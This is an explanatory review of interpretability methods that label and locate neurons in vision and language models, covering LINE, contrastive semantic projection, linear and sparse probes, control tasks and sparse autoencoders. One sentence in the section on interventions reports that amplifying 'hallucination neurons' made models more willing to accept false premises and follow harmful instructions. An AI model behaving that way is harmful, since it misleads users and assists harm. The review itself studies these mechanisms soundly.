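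Describe-and-Dissect (Bai and colleagues, 2025) needs no training because it chains three existing models. The first captions crops of the exemplars, and a language model condenses these captions into candidate labels. An image generator then draws the candidates, and the method checks how highly the new pictures rank among the neuron's activations. Its labels tend to be too broad, such as "various perched creatures". Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to the crops, which can be hard to recognise without their surroundings.

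An agent can do more than describe a fixed set of pictures. In MAIA (2024), a language model that can view images uses tools to select exemplars, generate new pictures and edit existing ones. If the exemplars were all floppy-eared dogs, such an agent could generate a floppy-eared rabbit to test whether the neuron responds to the ears or to the dog. OpenMAIA (2025) builds the same kind of agent from openly available models. Zaigrajew and colleagues consider these agents complex and hard to follow, but they leave both out of their comparisons, so their results don't show which approach gives better labels.

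### How LINE searches for a label

LINE also runs experiments on the neuron, but in a fixed order. It needs only the neuron's activations, not the network's weights. Its language model, the fairly small Llama 3.1 8B, is given a scoreboard of concepts and how strongly each one activates the neuron, but no images.

1. To start the scoreboard, LINE runs 50 photographs of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through the network. It takes the five class names with the highest scores and five others at random.
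2. The language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
3. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draws five pictures of the concept from varied angles and in varied lighting.
4. LINE runs the pictures through the network and adds the concept to the scoreboard with its score.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the language model reads the three best concepts and proposes one that sums them up. LINE draws and scores this summary too.

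The label is the concept with the highest score. The score of a concept t is the neuron's mean activation on the n pictures of it:

s(t) = (1/n) Σ a(x), summed over the pictures x of t

LINE scores the ten starting concepts on generated pictures as well, so that all the scores are comparable.

In one of the worked examples in the language model's instructions, soccer ball, ladybug, dice and dalmatian have high scores, hammer and envelope have low scores, and the answer given is "polka dots". LINE can find concepts outside the hierarchy this way, because classes from distant branches may share a feature that no class is named after. If Siberian huskies and Siamese cats both scored highly, the language model might suggest "blue eyes".

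A neuron that responds only to blue-eyed huskies would be harder to describe, because its scoreboard might look much like that of a neuron that responds to all huskies. The language model also has instructions to generalise, unify or combine the best concepts, but none to divide one.

### From "pool table" to "weightlifting"

Zaigrajew and colleagues publish the full search for neuron 1255 in a late layer of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes. At the start, "pool table" led with a score of 0.88, followed by "dumbbell" (0.72), "barbell" (0.62) and "parallel bars" (0.35). The remaining labels, such as "beer glass" and "pier", scored 0.27 or less. The language model then made these proposals:

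| Round | Concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

The language model arrived at "weightlifting" by reasoning that pool tables, dumbbells and barbells all involve weights. Pool tables don't, but the mistake did not affect the score, which depends only on how the network responds to the pictures.

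The search found nothing better in the next seven rounds. Three of the ten proposals repeated starting labels, because the list of forbidden answers covers only the language model's own earlier proposals. Most of the others were variations on bars and weights. None of them explains why pool tables activate the neuron more than dumbbells do. Pictures of weightlifting probably show people and a gym as well as the weights, so the neuron may respond to rooms for indoor sports and games, a kind of concept the search never tried.

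### How much does the writing add?

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three earlier methods on 100 neurons from each of six networks. They used the CoSy benchmark, which generates images of each label and uses AUC to measure how well the neuron's activations separate these images from ordinary photographs.

| Method | AUC, all six networks | AUC, four convolutional networks | Correlation, all six |
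|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE, starting labels only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.041 |

The other two networks are vision transformers. A bug in the Describe-and-Dissect code affects that method's results on them, so the second column gives a fairer comparison for it. INVERT was also at a disadvantage because it could use only one label per neuron. With formulas of up to three labels, its overall AUC rises to 0.88.

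The second row shows how well LINE does if it returns the best label on its starting scoreboard, with nothing written by the language model. This version's AUC is 0.90, so about half of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect comes from choosing among ImageNet class names by their scores on generated pictures. The language model wrote the winning label for 25% of neurons on average, and for up to 44% in one setting, while a class name won for the rest.

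Generated labels matter more when the right class name is missing. When Zaigrajew and colleagues cut the pool of starting labels to a tenth of its size, the share of winning labels written by the language model rose to as much as 58%. AUC fell by no more than 0.06 on any network.

LINE and CoSy share an image generator, which gives LINE some advantage, so Zaigrajew and colleagues added a test without generated images. They use SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to score how well each label fits every photograph in a dataset, then correlate these scores with the neuron's activations. They report the correlations multiplied by ten, so LINE's 0.47 is a correlation of 0.047.

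That correlation of 0.047 is the highest overall, but it accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in a neuron's activation. A low figure is partly to be expected, because most photographs don't show the concept and the neuron's activation varies on those too. The written labels add almost nothing by this measure, since the starting labels alone reach 0.045. On the two networks trained to recognise scenes, Describe-and-Dissect has higher correlations than LINE.

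### Where the search goes wrong

Using mean activation as the score favours narrow labels. If a share p of the pictures of pets show dogs and the rest show cats, then

s(pet) = p · s(dog) + (1 − p) · s(cat)

This average can never exceed the larger of the two scores. In the toy example of a neuron that responds to pets, the dog pictures have a mean activation of 0.85 and the cat picture has 0.6, so LINE would return "dog" even if the language model had proposed "pet". The summary step is meant to produce broader labels, but LINE returns a summary only if it scores higher than the other labels on the same measure. In a longer test with 20 rounds, the summary step supplied about 4% of the final labels.

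The search also depends on its starting labels. For neuron 755 in another ResNet-50, which is associated with the class "bathing cap", LINE returned "graduation attire", and its pictures activated the neuron only weakly compared with a rival method's. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that none of the starting labels was related to the neuron's real concept, so the language model had nothing relevant to work from.

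Polysemantic neurons cause a related problem. Once one concept scores highest, the language model keeps proposing variations on it and misses whatever else activates the neuron. Zaigrajew and colleagues recommend reading the whole list of scored concepts instead of only the top label.

A correct label gets a low score if the generator cannot draw it, which rules out specialised fields that lack good generators, such as medical and satellite imaging. A meaningless phrase can also get a high score if its pictures activate the neuron. LINE labelled a neuron in the vision transformer DINOv3 "longhorned vehicle", with an AUC of 0.95. CLIP-Dissect labelled it "elk" and INVERT labelled it "antelope", both with AUCs below 0.8. The neuron may respond to something horn-shaped, but a reader would have to look at the generated pictures to find out.

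LINE is also slow. When Zaigrajew and colleagues timed it, it took six to nine minutes per neuron and spent 88% of that time generating images. At that speed, a layer of 2,048 neurons would take well over a week, whereas CLIP-Dissect takes minutes.

### Similar pictures that leave the neuron quiet

A captioner that is given only exemplars cannot tell which of their shared features activates the neuron. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cartons. If many of its exemplars show cats sitting in cartons, a captioner may well answer "cat". The captioner can also give an answer that is correct but too general, such as "dog" for a neuron that responds to a particular breed, since every exemplar of the breed also shows a dog.

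Pictures of cats without cartons would settle the matter, because they leave the neuron quiet. Bouanani and colleagues look for such contrastive examples automatically. For each exemplar x⁺, they pick the most similar picture on which the neuron's activation a(x) is below its average μ:

x⁻ = arg max φ(x⁺) · φ(x), over all x with a(x) < μ

Here φ(x) is the picture's CLIP embedding, scaled to length 1.

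In the floppy-ears example, the most similar quiet pictures would probably include brown dogs with upright ears, which would show that "dog AND brown" is wrong. For blue-eyed huskies, the quiet pictures would ideally show brown-eyed huskies. The method works only if the dataset contains such pictures, but nobody has to label them.

FALCON deletes any word that fits the weakly activating pictures, so it can discard words that are partly right. Bouanani and colleagues instead use contrastive examples first to write candidate labels and then to choose among them.

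In one method, a vision-language model is given a grid of nine exemplars and a grid of nine contrastive examples, then prompted to name three concepts that all the exemplars show and the contrastive examples lack. A test of this method used 200 latents of a sparse autoencoder, which are learned directions treated as units in place of neurons. On average, 529 of the 600 labels were distinct, compared with 390 when the model was given only exemplars. One latent's exemplars showed women in varied settings, and its contrastive examples showed mainly men. With both grids, the model's labels consistently mentioned women. The new labels also correlated better with the latents' activations, by up to 18%, for all but one of the vision-language models tested.

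### Subtracting what the pictures share

Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), their method for choosing a label, removes from each exemplar's embedding what it shares with its contrastive example:

v = φ(x⁺) − γ ( φ(x⁺) · φ(x⁻) ) φ(x⁻)

The setting γ runs from 0, which removes nothing, to 1, which removes everything in the direction of the contrastive example. CSP sums the results for all exemplars, weighting those with higher activations more heavily, and chooses the phrase whose embedding best matches the sum.

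Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, one for "carton" and one for "cat". A cat in a carton might have the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and a cat without a carton (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.8.

| γ | Remaining vector | Score for "carton" | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |

Without the subtraction "cat" wins, and with either amount of it "carton" wins.

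Bouanani and colleagues tested CSP on 200 units from each of two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders. They made pictures of each chosen label, then divided the unit's mean activation on them by its highest activation on real photographs. The table gives averages over the four models. CSP extends SemanticLens, and Linear Explanations fits labels to a neuron's whole range of activations.

| Method | ImageNet-21k names only | Plus labels written from exemplars | Plus labels written with contrastive examples |
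|---|---|---|---|
| CSP (γ = 1) | 40.9% | 43.9% | 45.0% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5% | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1% | 40.2% | 40.1% |
| SemanticLens | 35.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% |

CSP comes first in every column. Adding written labels to the fixed list improves every method by about three percentage points, even though the list already contained the names of thousands of ImageNet categories. Writing the labels with contrastive examples adds only about one more point, and nothing for Linear Explanations.

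When both methods can use the contrastive labels, Linear Explanations has the highest correlation with SigLIP scores, at 0.28, followed by CSP at 0.26. These correlations are far higher than those in the tests of LINE. For CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Bouanani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.21, while Zaigrajew and colleagues report 0.033. Bouanani and colleagues tested only the units with the highest average activation, which may explain part of the gap.

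In one example of the benefit, nearly all the pictures that activate a latent most strongly contain a spider. CSP labeled the latent "spider web", which activated it strongly, while the other methods chose labels such as "spider" or "garden spider" that activated it weakly. One of the five strongest pictures shows a web with no spider.

The subtraction can also remove the concept itself. For a latent that responds to elephants, the contrastive examples were other animals from the same habitat. With γ at 1, CSP removed most of what makes an elephant an animal and returned "elephant tree", a plant. With γ at 0.5, it returned "African elephant".

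This happens more often when all the pictures look alike. Bouanani and colleagues applied CSP to 64 latents of a model for skin lesions, where exemplars and contrastive examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. Full subtraction leaves a vector only √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28 times as long as the original, and some of that is noise. With eight diagnoses as the only labels, CSP at γ = 1 had a correlation of 0.12 and CLIP-Dissect had 0.21. After the team added labels written with contrastive examples and set γ to 0.5, CSP reached 0.25 and CLIP-Dissect 0.23.

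One of the new labels was "longitudinal nail streaks", a visible sign that is not one of the eight diagnoses. The other methods tended to describe how the photograph was taken, which did not distinguish the exemplars from the quiet pictures. The result is encouraging for concepts finer than the training classes, but there is no established way to set γ. Values at or near 1 worked best on ordinary photographs and 0.5 worked best on skin lesions, and a user with no labelled data would not know which to choose.

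### Neurons that respond to an absence

Exemplars reveal nothing about a concept that lowers a neuron's activation, because the strongest pictures are those with as little of it as possible. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a picture x if adding the concept lowers its activation:

a(x with the concept) < a(x without it)

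A network can build a neuron that detects a concept's absence by giving it a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept. The new neuron also needs something that raises its activation, such as a second concept, so that there is an activation to lower. Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to sort images by whether they contain a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" acquired a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight from one that responds to green. The images that activate this output most strongly show only red and blue pixels, so nobody could guess from them that green matters.

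To find concepts that suppress a neuron, Hesse and colleagues look at the pictures that give it the lowest activations. They record the activations before the network sets negative values to zero, because after that step a suppressed neuron looks the same as one that doesn't respond.

They tested the idea on three ImageNet classifiers. For each neuron in a late layer, they took the 100 pictures that activate it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each.

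| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

In VGG-19, a random patch lowered the mean activation by 10%, and a least activating patch lowered it by 68%. The effect is smallest in the vision transformer. Some drop is unsurprising, because Hesse and colleagues chose the second kind of patch for its low activation. But that choice did not guarantee that the patch would lower the activation when a strongly activating picture filled the rest of the frame.

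The experiment also shows that NOT in Mu and Andreas's formulas, such as "water AND NOT blue", records where a channel is inactive, and that the excluded concept usually doesn't suppress the channel. For channels whose formula contains a NOT, Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the excluded concept. In VGG-19, the mean activation was 2.51, against 2.53 with random patches, and in ResNet-50 there was no difference.

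In the ResNet-50, suppression often seems to separate similar classes. One channel that matters for the class "Border Collie" is most active on patches of Border Collies and least active on patches of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. The label "Border Collie" would leave out the channel's response to Leonbergers. HINT's neuron 199, which Wang and colleagues describe as activating on birds' heads and deactivating on car wheels, may be a similar case. But Hesse and colleagues show only a few such channels, and their definition is loose because it includes any pattern that lowers the activation in some picture, whether or not a person would recognise it as a concept.

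Neither LINE nor the contrastive method of Bouanani and colleagues can currently name a concept that suppresses a neuron. LINE searches for concepts that raise the activation, and the contrastive method looks for what the exemplars have that the low-activation pictures lack. Reversing either search might work. For instance, a vision-language model could describe what the low-activation pictures share that the exemplars lack.

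Missing a suppressing concept can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on skin photographs in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. They then applied a standard correction that discourages the network from using a patch as evidence that a lesion is benign, but the network still used the lack of a patch as evidence of cancer. When they moved the patches to the malignant lesions, it recognised only 17% of those lesions. Adding a correction for the absence raised this to 43%, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. On photographs with no patches, overall accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, the same as for a network trained without the bias.

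## Can a probe find neurons for a concept that no dataset labels?

Most of the methods so far start from a neuron and look for a concept that fits it. With a probe, someone who suspects that a network represents floppy ears can start from that concept and look for its neurons. The concept doesn't need a name or a place in a hierarchy, but the probe needs some inputs that have the concept and some that lack it.

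### From a probe to its neurons

A linear probe takes the activations h₁, …, h_d of a layer's d neurons on an input and calculates

p = σ(w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d + b)

where σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that p is close to 1 on inputs with the concept (the positives) and close to 0 on the rest (the negatives). The network itself does not change. HINT's classifiers have almost the same form.

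A probe that does well on new inputs shows that the layer contains the concept, but not which neurons carry it. There are three common ways to find those:

- *Rank the neurons by weight.* The neurons with the largest |w_i| come first. This makes sense only if all the activations are on the same scale, because a neuron with values ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight.
- *Score each neuron alone.* The score can be AUC, or the difference between the neuron's mean activation on the positives and on the negatives. This doesn't require a probe at all.
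- *Restrict the probe to k neurons.* Training then has to find the k neurons that predict the concept best together.

The third way is sparse probing. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used it in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* to look for more than 100 properties of text in seven language models. Trying every set of k neurons is seldom possible, since a layer of 512 neurons has about 3 × 10²⁰ sets of ten. For small k, they used an algorithm that finds the best set without trying them all. For larger k, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and repeated the process. A popular shortcut adds an L1 penalty, λ Σ |w_i|, to the training loss, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero.

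Scoring neurons one at a time would probably miss the two husky neurons whose difference reveals eye colour, but a probe with k = 2 could find both. Gurnee and colleagues found a real case in a language model, where three neurons in an early layer each respond to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers checked.

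### One channel or many?

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used AlexNet and the Broden dataset to compare the best single channel for each concept with a weighted combination of all the channels in the layer. In the last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well for 76% of concepts when outlining the concept, and for 88% when detecting whether a picture contained it.

They also trained probes on only the channels with the largest weights. When the task was to say whether a picture contained the concept, accuracy stopped improving at about 50 channels for most types of concept and at about 15 for scenes. Detecting a concept therefore usually takes more than one channel, but not the whole layer.

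The exceptions matter most for unlabelled concepts. The combination did worse than the best single channel on 133 concepts in the second task, and 103 of those had 20 or fewer positive training pictures. With so few, the probe overfitted, learning accidental features of those pictures. A linear probe on 256 channels can fit any labelling of up to 257 pictures, unless their activations happen to line up in unusual ways, so fitting that few training pictures is no evidence that the probe has learned the concept.

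Scoring neurons one at a time can also produce chance matches when there are few examples. With five positives and five negatives, an unrelated neuron has a 1 in 126 chance of separating them perfectly in either direction, so about four neurons in a layer of 512 unrelated ones would do so. With ten of each, the chance for each neuron falls to about 1 in 92,000.

### Where the examples come from

Ten or twenty hand-picked pictures are enough to start with, but they may have more in common than the concept. If most of the floppy-eared dogs are lying on sofas, the probe may find neurons for sofas.

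An image or text generator can supply hundreds of positives, but they carry the generator's style, which a probe can easily learn. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, studied BERT, an older language model not trained to recognise machine-written text. For each of six text generators, between 45 and 62 of BERT's 9,216 units were enough to tell generated text from human writing with 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy. A probe trained on generated positives and human-written negatives could therefore succeed without detecting the intended concept. Generated pictures probably pose the same risk. If the negatives are also generated, with the same instructions apart from the ears, the general style no longer distinguishes the two sets, but the probe could still learn other things the generator associates with floppy ears, such as spaniels.

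A model can instead sort existing photographs or texts, which avoids the generator's style but passes the model's mistakes on to the probe. If CLIP judges ears by breed, the probe will learn to do the same. Labelling by a simple rule can also introduce mistakes. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, looked for neurons that predict when a language model will give a false answer. They sampled ten answers to each question and labelled them false if none contained the reference answer. If the model answered correctly but never used the reference's wording, its answers would be labelled false, so the probe might partly learn to detect unusual wording.

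The last option is to cluster the activations and use the clusters as labels, as Yang and colleagues did to recover the original classes of CIFAR-10. This doesn't require anyone to think of the concept in advance, but a cluster may reflect the background or the lighting. The probe's accuracy can't rule this out, because the clusters come from the same activations that the probe takes as input, so a well-separated cluster is easy to predict whatever it represents.

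### Why the negatives must come from the same class

This example adds many photographs without dogs to the 200 dogs from the earlier example, of which 40 have floppy ears and 160 have upright ears. In this example, three neurons matter, and each is either on or off. As before, 30 of the floppy-eared dogs and 20 of the others are brown. The remaining figures are invented. Each score is the neuron's rate of activity on the positives minus its rate on the negatives, in percentage points.

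| Neuron responds to | Floppy-eared dogs | Upright-eared dogs | Pictures without dogs | Score, negatives without dogs | Score, upright-eared negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 98% | 98% | 2% | 96 | 0 |
| floppy ears | 80% | 5% | 2% | 78 | 75 |
| brown coats | 75% | 12.5% | 5% | 70 | 62.5 |

If the negatives were chosen at random from all the photographs, almost none would contain dogs, so the dog neuron would rank first. A probe restricted to one neuron would select it and reach 98% accuracy, but would also classify 98% of the upright-eared dogs as floppy-eared. If the negatives were upright-eared dogs instead, the dog neuron would be useless and the ear neuron would rank first.

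The brown-coat neuron is still a close second because coat and ears are correlated in this dataset. Using all 20 brown upright-eared dogs but only seven of the others makes 74% of the negatives brown. This lowers the coat neuron's score to about 1 but leaves only 27 negatives.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the same trade-off for neurons that respond to politicians. If the negatives are random words, the probe cannot distinguish "politician" from "person". If the negatives are only the names of other people, it cannot distinguish "politician" from "anything political". Likewise, comparing dogs only with other dogs cannot show whether a neuron responds to floppy ears just on dogs or also on rabbits, so a further test with rabbits is needed.

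After the probe finds a neuron, it also helps to look at everything that activates that neuron. One neuron in their study detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of its raw activation counts. The rest were section headings, which are so rare in ordinary text that a random sample of negatives contained hardly any.

### Has the probe learned the concept or only the task?

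A probe is a trained model, so it might learn the task from information that has little to do with the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes read activations from ELMo, an early language model, and predicted each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

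| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but is far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised a lot.

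Breed is the likely shortcut for floppy ears. A probe could learn that spaniels and beagles count as positives without detecting ears. A control in the style of Hewitt and Liang would give each breed a random label and check whether the probe learns those labels just as well.

A stricter control shuffles the real labels within each breed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could partly predict success from position alone. To rule this out, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other. If every dog of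 a breed had the same ears, shuffling within breeds would change nothing, and the test would correctly show no evidence of anything beyond breed.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its probe scored 74% on a control task, although the paper's other tests suggested that this type of probe was the least prone to learning the task itself. Activations that identify a word also give a probe the information it needs to predict that word's random label. Low selectivity therefore casts doubt on a probe's result but doesn't prove that the layer lacks the concept.

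### Which neurons get the credit?

A probe can predict a concept well and still rank the neurons badly. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) separated prediction quality from ranking quality by giving one probe the neuron ranking from another. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of BERT. In about half, one type of probe did better with neurons in random or even worst-first order than another type did with its own best-first ranking. Accuracy therefore depended on the probe as well as the ranking, so rankings can only be compared fairly by using the same probe for all of them.

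Correlated neurons cause a different problem. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activation and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, so the probe may arbitrarily keep A and drop B. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, is 4 for (2, 0) but 2 for (1, 1), so it favors splitting the weight equally. Both neurons may then rank below a less informative one that has no duplicate.

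This has affected a prominent claim by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's neurons can predict whether its answer to a factual question will be false. They selected the neurons with an L1 penalty. On trivia questions, probes on these neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time in six models, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons.

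Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on two small models. Prediction again worked, though only modestly on one of the three sets of questions. But in their main model, which has 348,160 neurons, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with a neuron the probe left out. When they resampled the training data, the IoU between selections averaged 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the questions. With an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the selected neurons still ranked near the top. The probes detect false answers, but many other sets of neurons might also have worked.

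One remedy is to remove the selected neurons, train a new probe and repeat until accuracy drops, which reveals the duplicates. Another is to combine the two penalties, as *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) does, so that the probe can give weight to both single neurons and groups.

### Does the network use these neurons?

Even a perfect list shows only where a probe can read the concept. Antverg and Belinkov tested whether the model used the neurons by changing them and looking at the words it then predicted. Setting neurons to zero did little. In most cases, they could zero 200 to 400 of a layer's 768 units without any effect. Shifting the activations towards another value of the attribute worked much better:

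h′ = h + α (q_new − q_old)

Here q_old and q_new are the average activations for the old and new values, such as masculine and feminine, and α is larger for higher-ranked neurons. In one layer, shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender made the model predict the same word in the wrong gender 37% of the time, while zeroing the same 50 neurons never did.

They had selected these neurons by the difference in mean activation, the simplest of the three rankings they tested. It was the most effective ranking for changing the model's output in most cases, although its probe accuracy was usually lower than that of the other two. The neurons that are best for detecting a concept are therefore not always the ones the network relies on. The ranking also selected neurons with other functions, since 49% of the predictions in the Spanish example were wrong in some way.

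Interventions also need a comparison. Cavus and colleagues switched off nine selected neurons, and accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. They describe this as an effect beyond that of random neurons, but their significance test only compares the model with and without the selected neurons. Switching off random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may have nothing to do with the selection. Any drop is also odd if these neurons promote false answers. The original study has broader evidence, since amplifying the neurons generally made the models more willing to accept false premises and follow harmful instructions. This suggests the neurons affect compliance, which is broader than the concept the probe was meant to find.

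Blicharz and Grunwald copied BERT's activations from machine-written texts into human-written ones. This changed their probe's prediction in 1% to 8% of cases, at least about ten times as often as when they copied the activations of random units. But the prediction came from the probe, so the test doesn't show whether BERT itself uses the difference between the two kinds of text.

### Measuring a fixed set of concepts

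Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, scores neurons without training a probe and puts most of the effort into the examples. The study covers OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for computer code, and 188 constructs of the Python programming language, such as the "for" loop. A program generates two sets of prompts, A and B, for each construct, and a third set, C, that all the constructs share:

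- Set A contains the construct.
- Set B contains the same word in another role, for example "for" inside a comment.
- Set C is ordinary code and shows how each neuron normally behaves.

If μ₀ and σ₀ are a neuron's mean and standard deviation on set C at the same kind of position, the profile has one number per neuron:

profile = mean over A of (a − μ₀)/σ₀ − mean over B of (a − μ₀)/σ₀

where a is the neuron's activation. A value of 2 means that the neuron responds to the construct more strongly than to the word alone, by two of its usual standard deviations. Set B serves the same purpose as the upright-eared dogs, because it removes neurons that respond only to the word.

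Wilam generated sets A and B twice, with different surrounding code, and the two profiles had a median cosine similarity of 0.986. It counts the 5% of neurons with the largest values (7,373 of 147,456) as a construct's carriers. That cut-off is a choice, and it gives a long list spread over many layers. The carriers do seem to affect the model's predictions. For 14 of 16 constructs where grammar fixes what comes next, switching off the carriers raised prediction error more than switching off the average random set did.

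The profiles also separate uses of a single word. Python uses "for" both in loops and in comprehensions, a compact form for building lists. The carriers of the two uses overlap by about 25%, compared with 5% expected by chance and 87% between two sets of prompts for the loop. An ordinary probe is less informative here because it separates set A from set B with at least 99% accuracy for nearly every construct in the trained model, which leaves almost no differences to compare.

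Careful generation didn't remove every unwanted difference between sets A and B. For eight constructs, including the loop, the frequency of any surrounding construct was supposed to differ by at most 15 percentage points between the sets, but the largest gaps were between 19 and 68 points. The imbalance could be corrected for only two of the eight, and the correction moved their profiles by about 3 and 5.5 times the distance between the two original sets of prompts.

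Wilam states that its method reads only named constructs and cannot discover concepts. A neuron that is not among the carriers of any construct may still respond to something the prompts don't contain. Probes have the same limit unless their examples come from clusters, because someone otherwise has to suspect a concept before gathering examples of it. Wilam regards sparse autoencoders as a complement because they can propose unnamed concepts, which a profile can then test.

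## Can units be separated and grouped before anyone names them?

Researchers can look for units using only the activations, without a concept in mind, and describe them afterwards. The simplest version starts with one neuron that responds to several things.

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, split such a neuron in four steps:

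1. They take the 100 pictures that activate the neuron most, and represent each picture by the activations of every neuron in the layer.
2. They merge the nearest pictures into clusters, and keep merging until the remaining clusters are further apart than a chosen threshold.
3. They regroup the pictures into the same number of clusters with k-means, then drop outliers and any cluster with fewer than five pictures.
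4. They average the activations in each cluster. The result is a direction in the layer, which they call a concept vector.

Neuron 35 in a late layer of Inception v3 responds to apples and to sports, and three of its exemplars show net-like patterns. The method found one concept vector for apples and one for sports. It dropped the net-like patterns because three exemplars are too few.

The threshold sets how fine the concepts are. The exemplars of neuron 1 are underwater pictures, which split into scuba divers and general scenes such as coral, but form a single cluster at a higher threshold. The activations do not determine which grouping is right. "Scuba diver" is also an ImageNet class, so this split is no finer than ImageNet's classes.

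Eight people looked at pictures for some of the concept vectors. They always spotted an intruder from another cluster, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. This shows that the clusters look coherent, but intruders are easy to spot when the clusters are as different as apples and sports fields.

A bigger problem is that the clusters depend on the whole layer, so differences in background could split a neuron that responds only to floppy ears into two concepts.

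### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for directions across a whole layer instead of one neuron at a time. It is a small network with two parts:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder maps x, the layer's n activations on one input, to f, the activations of m latents. The function σ sets negative values to zero. The decoder then approximately reconstructs x from f. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and these directions form the dictionary. There are usually more latents than neurons (m > n).

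Training needs no labels. It reduces the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty, which keeps most latents at zero on any one input. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the penalty also makes latents less active than they should be, which harms the reconstruction. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents on each input. JumpReLU SAEs instead learn a threshold for each latent and set activations below it to zero.

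The earlier example of superposition had two neurons and three concepts, drawn as arrows 120 degrees apart. Suppose an SAE has learned these three directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and uses the same weights in its encoder. Each concept has a strength of 2 when present:

| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
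| B | −1 | 1.73 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1.73 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A and B | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first three rows, one latent is active and the reconstruction is perfect, although neither neuron stands for a single concept. In the last row, the latents are only half as strong as they should be. SAEs therefore rely on most concepts being absent from most inputs.

Latents are usually said to be easier to read than neurons because, with enough latents, each concept can have its own. Leask and colleagues state this advantage but do not measure it. A readable latent also does not prove that the network learned something. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on language models with random weights still yielded plausible descriptions.

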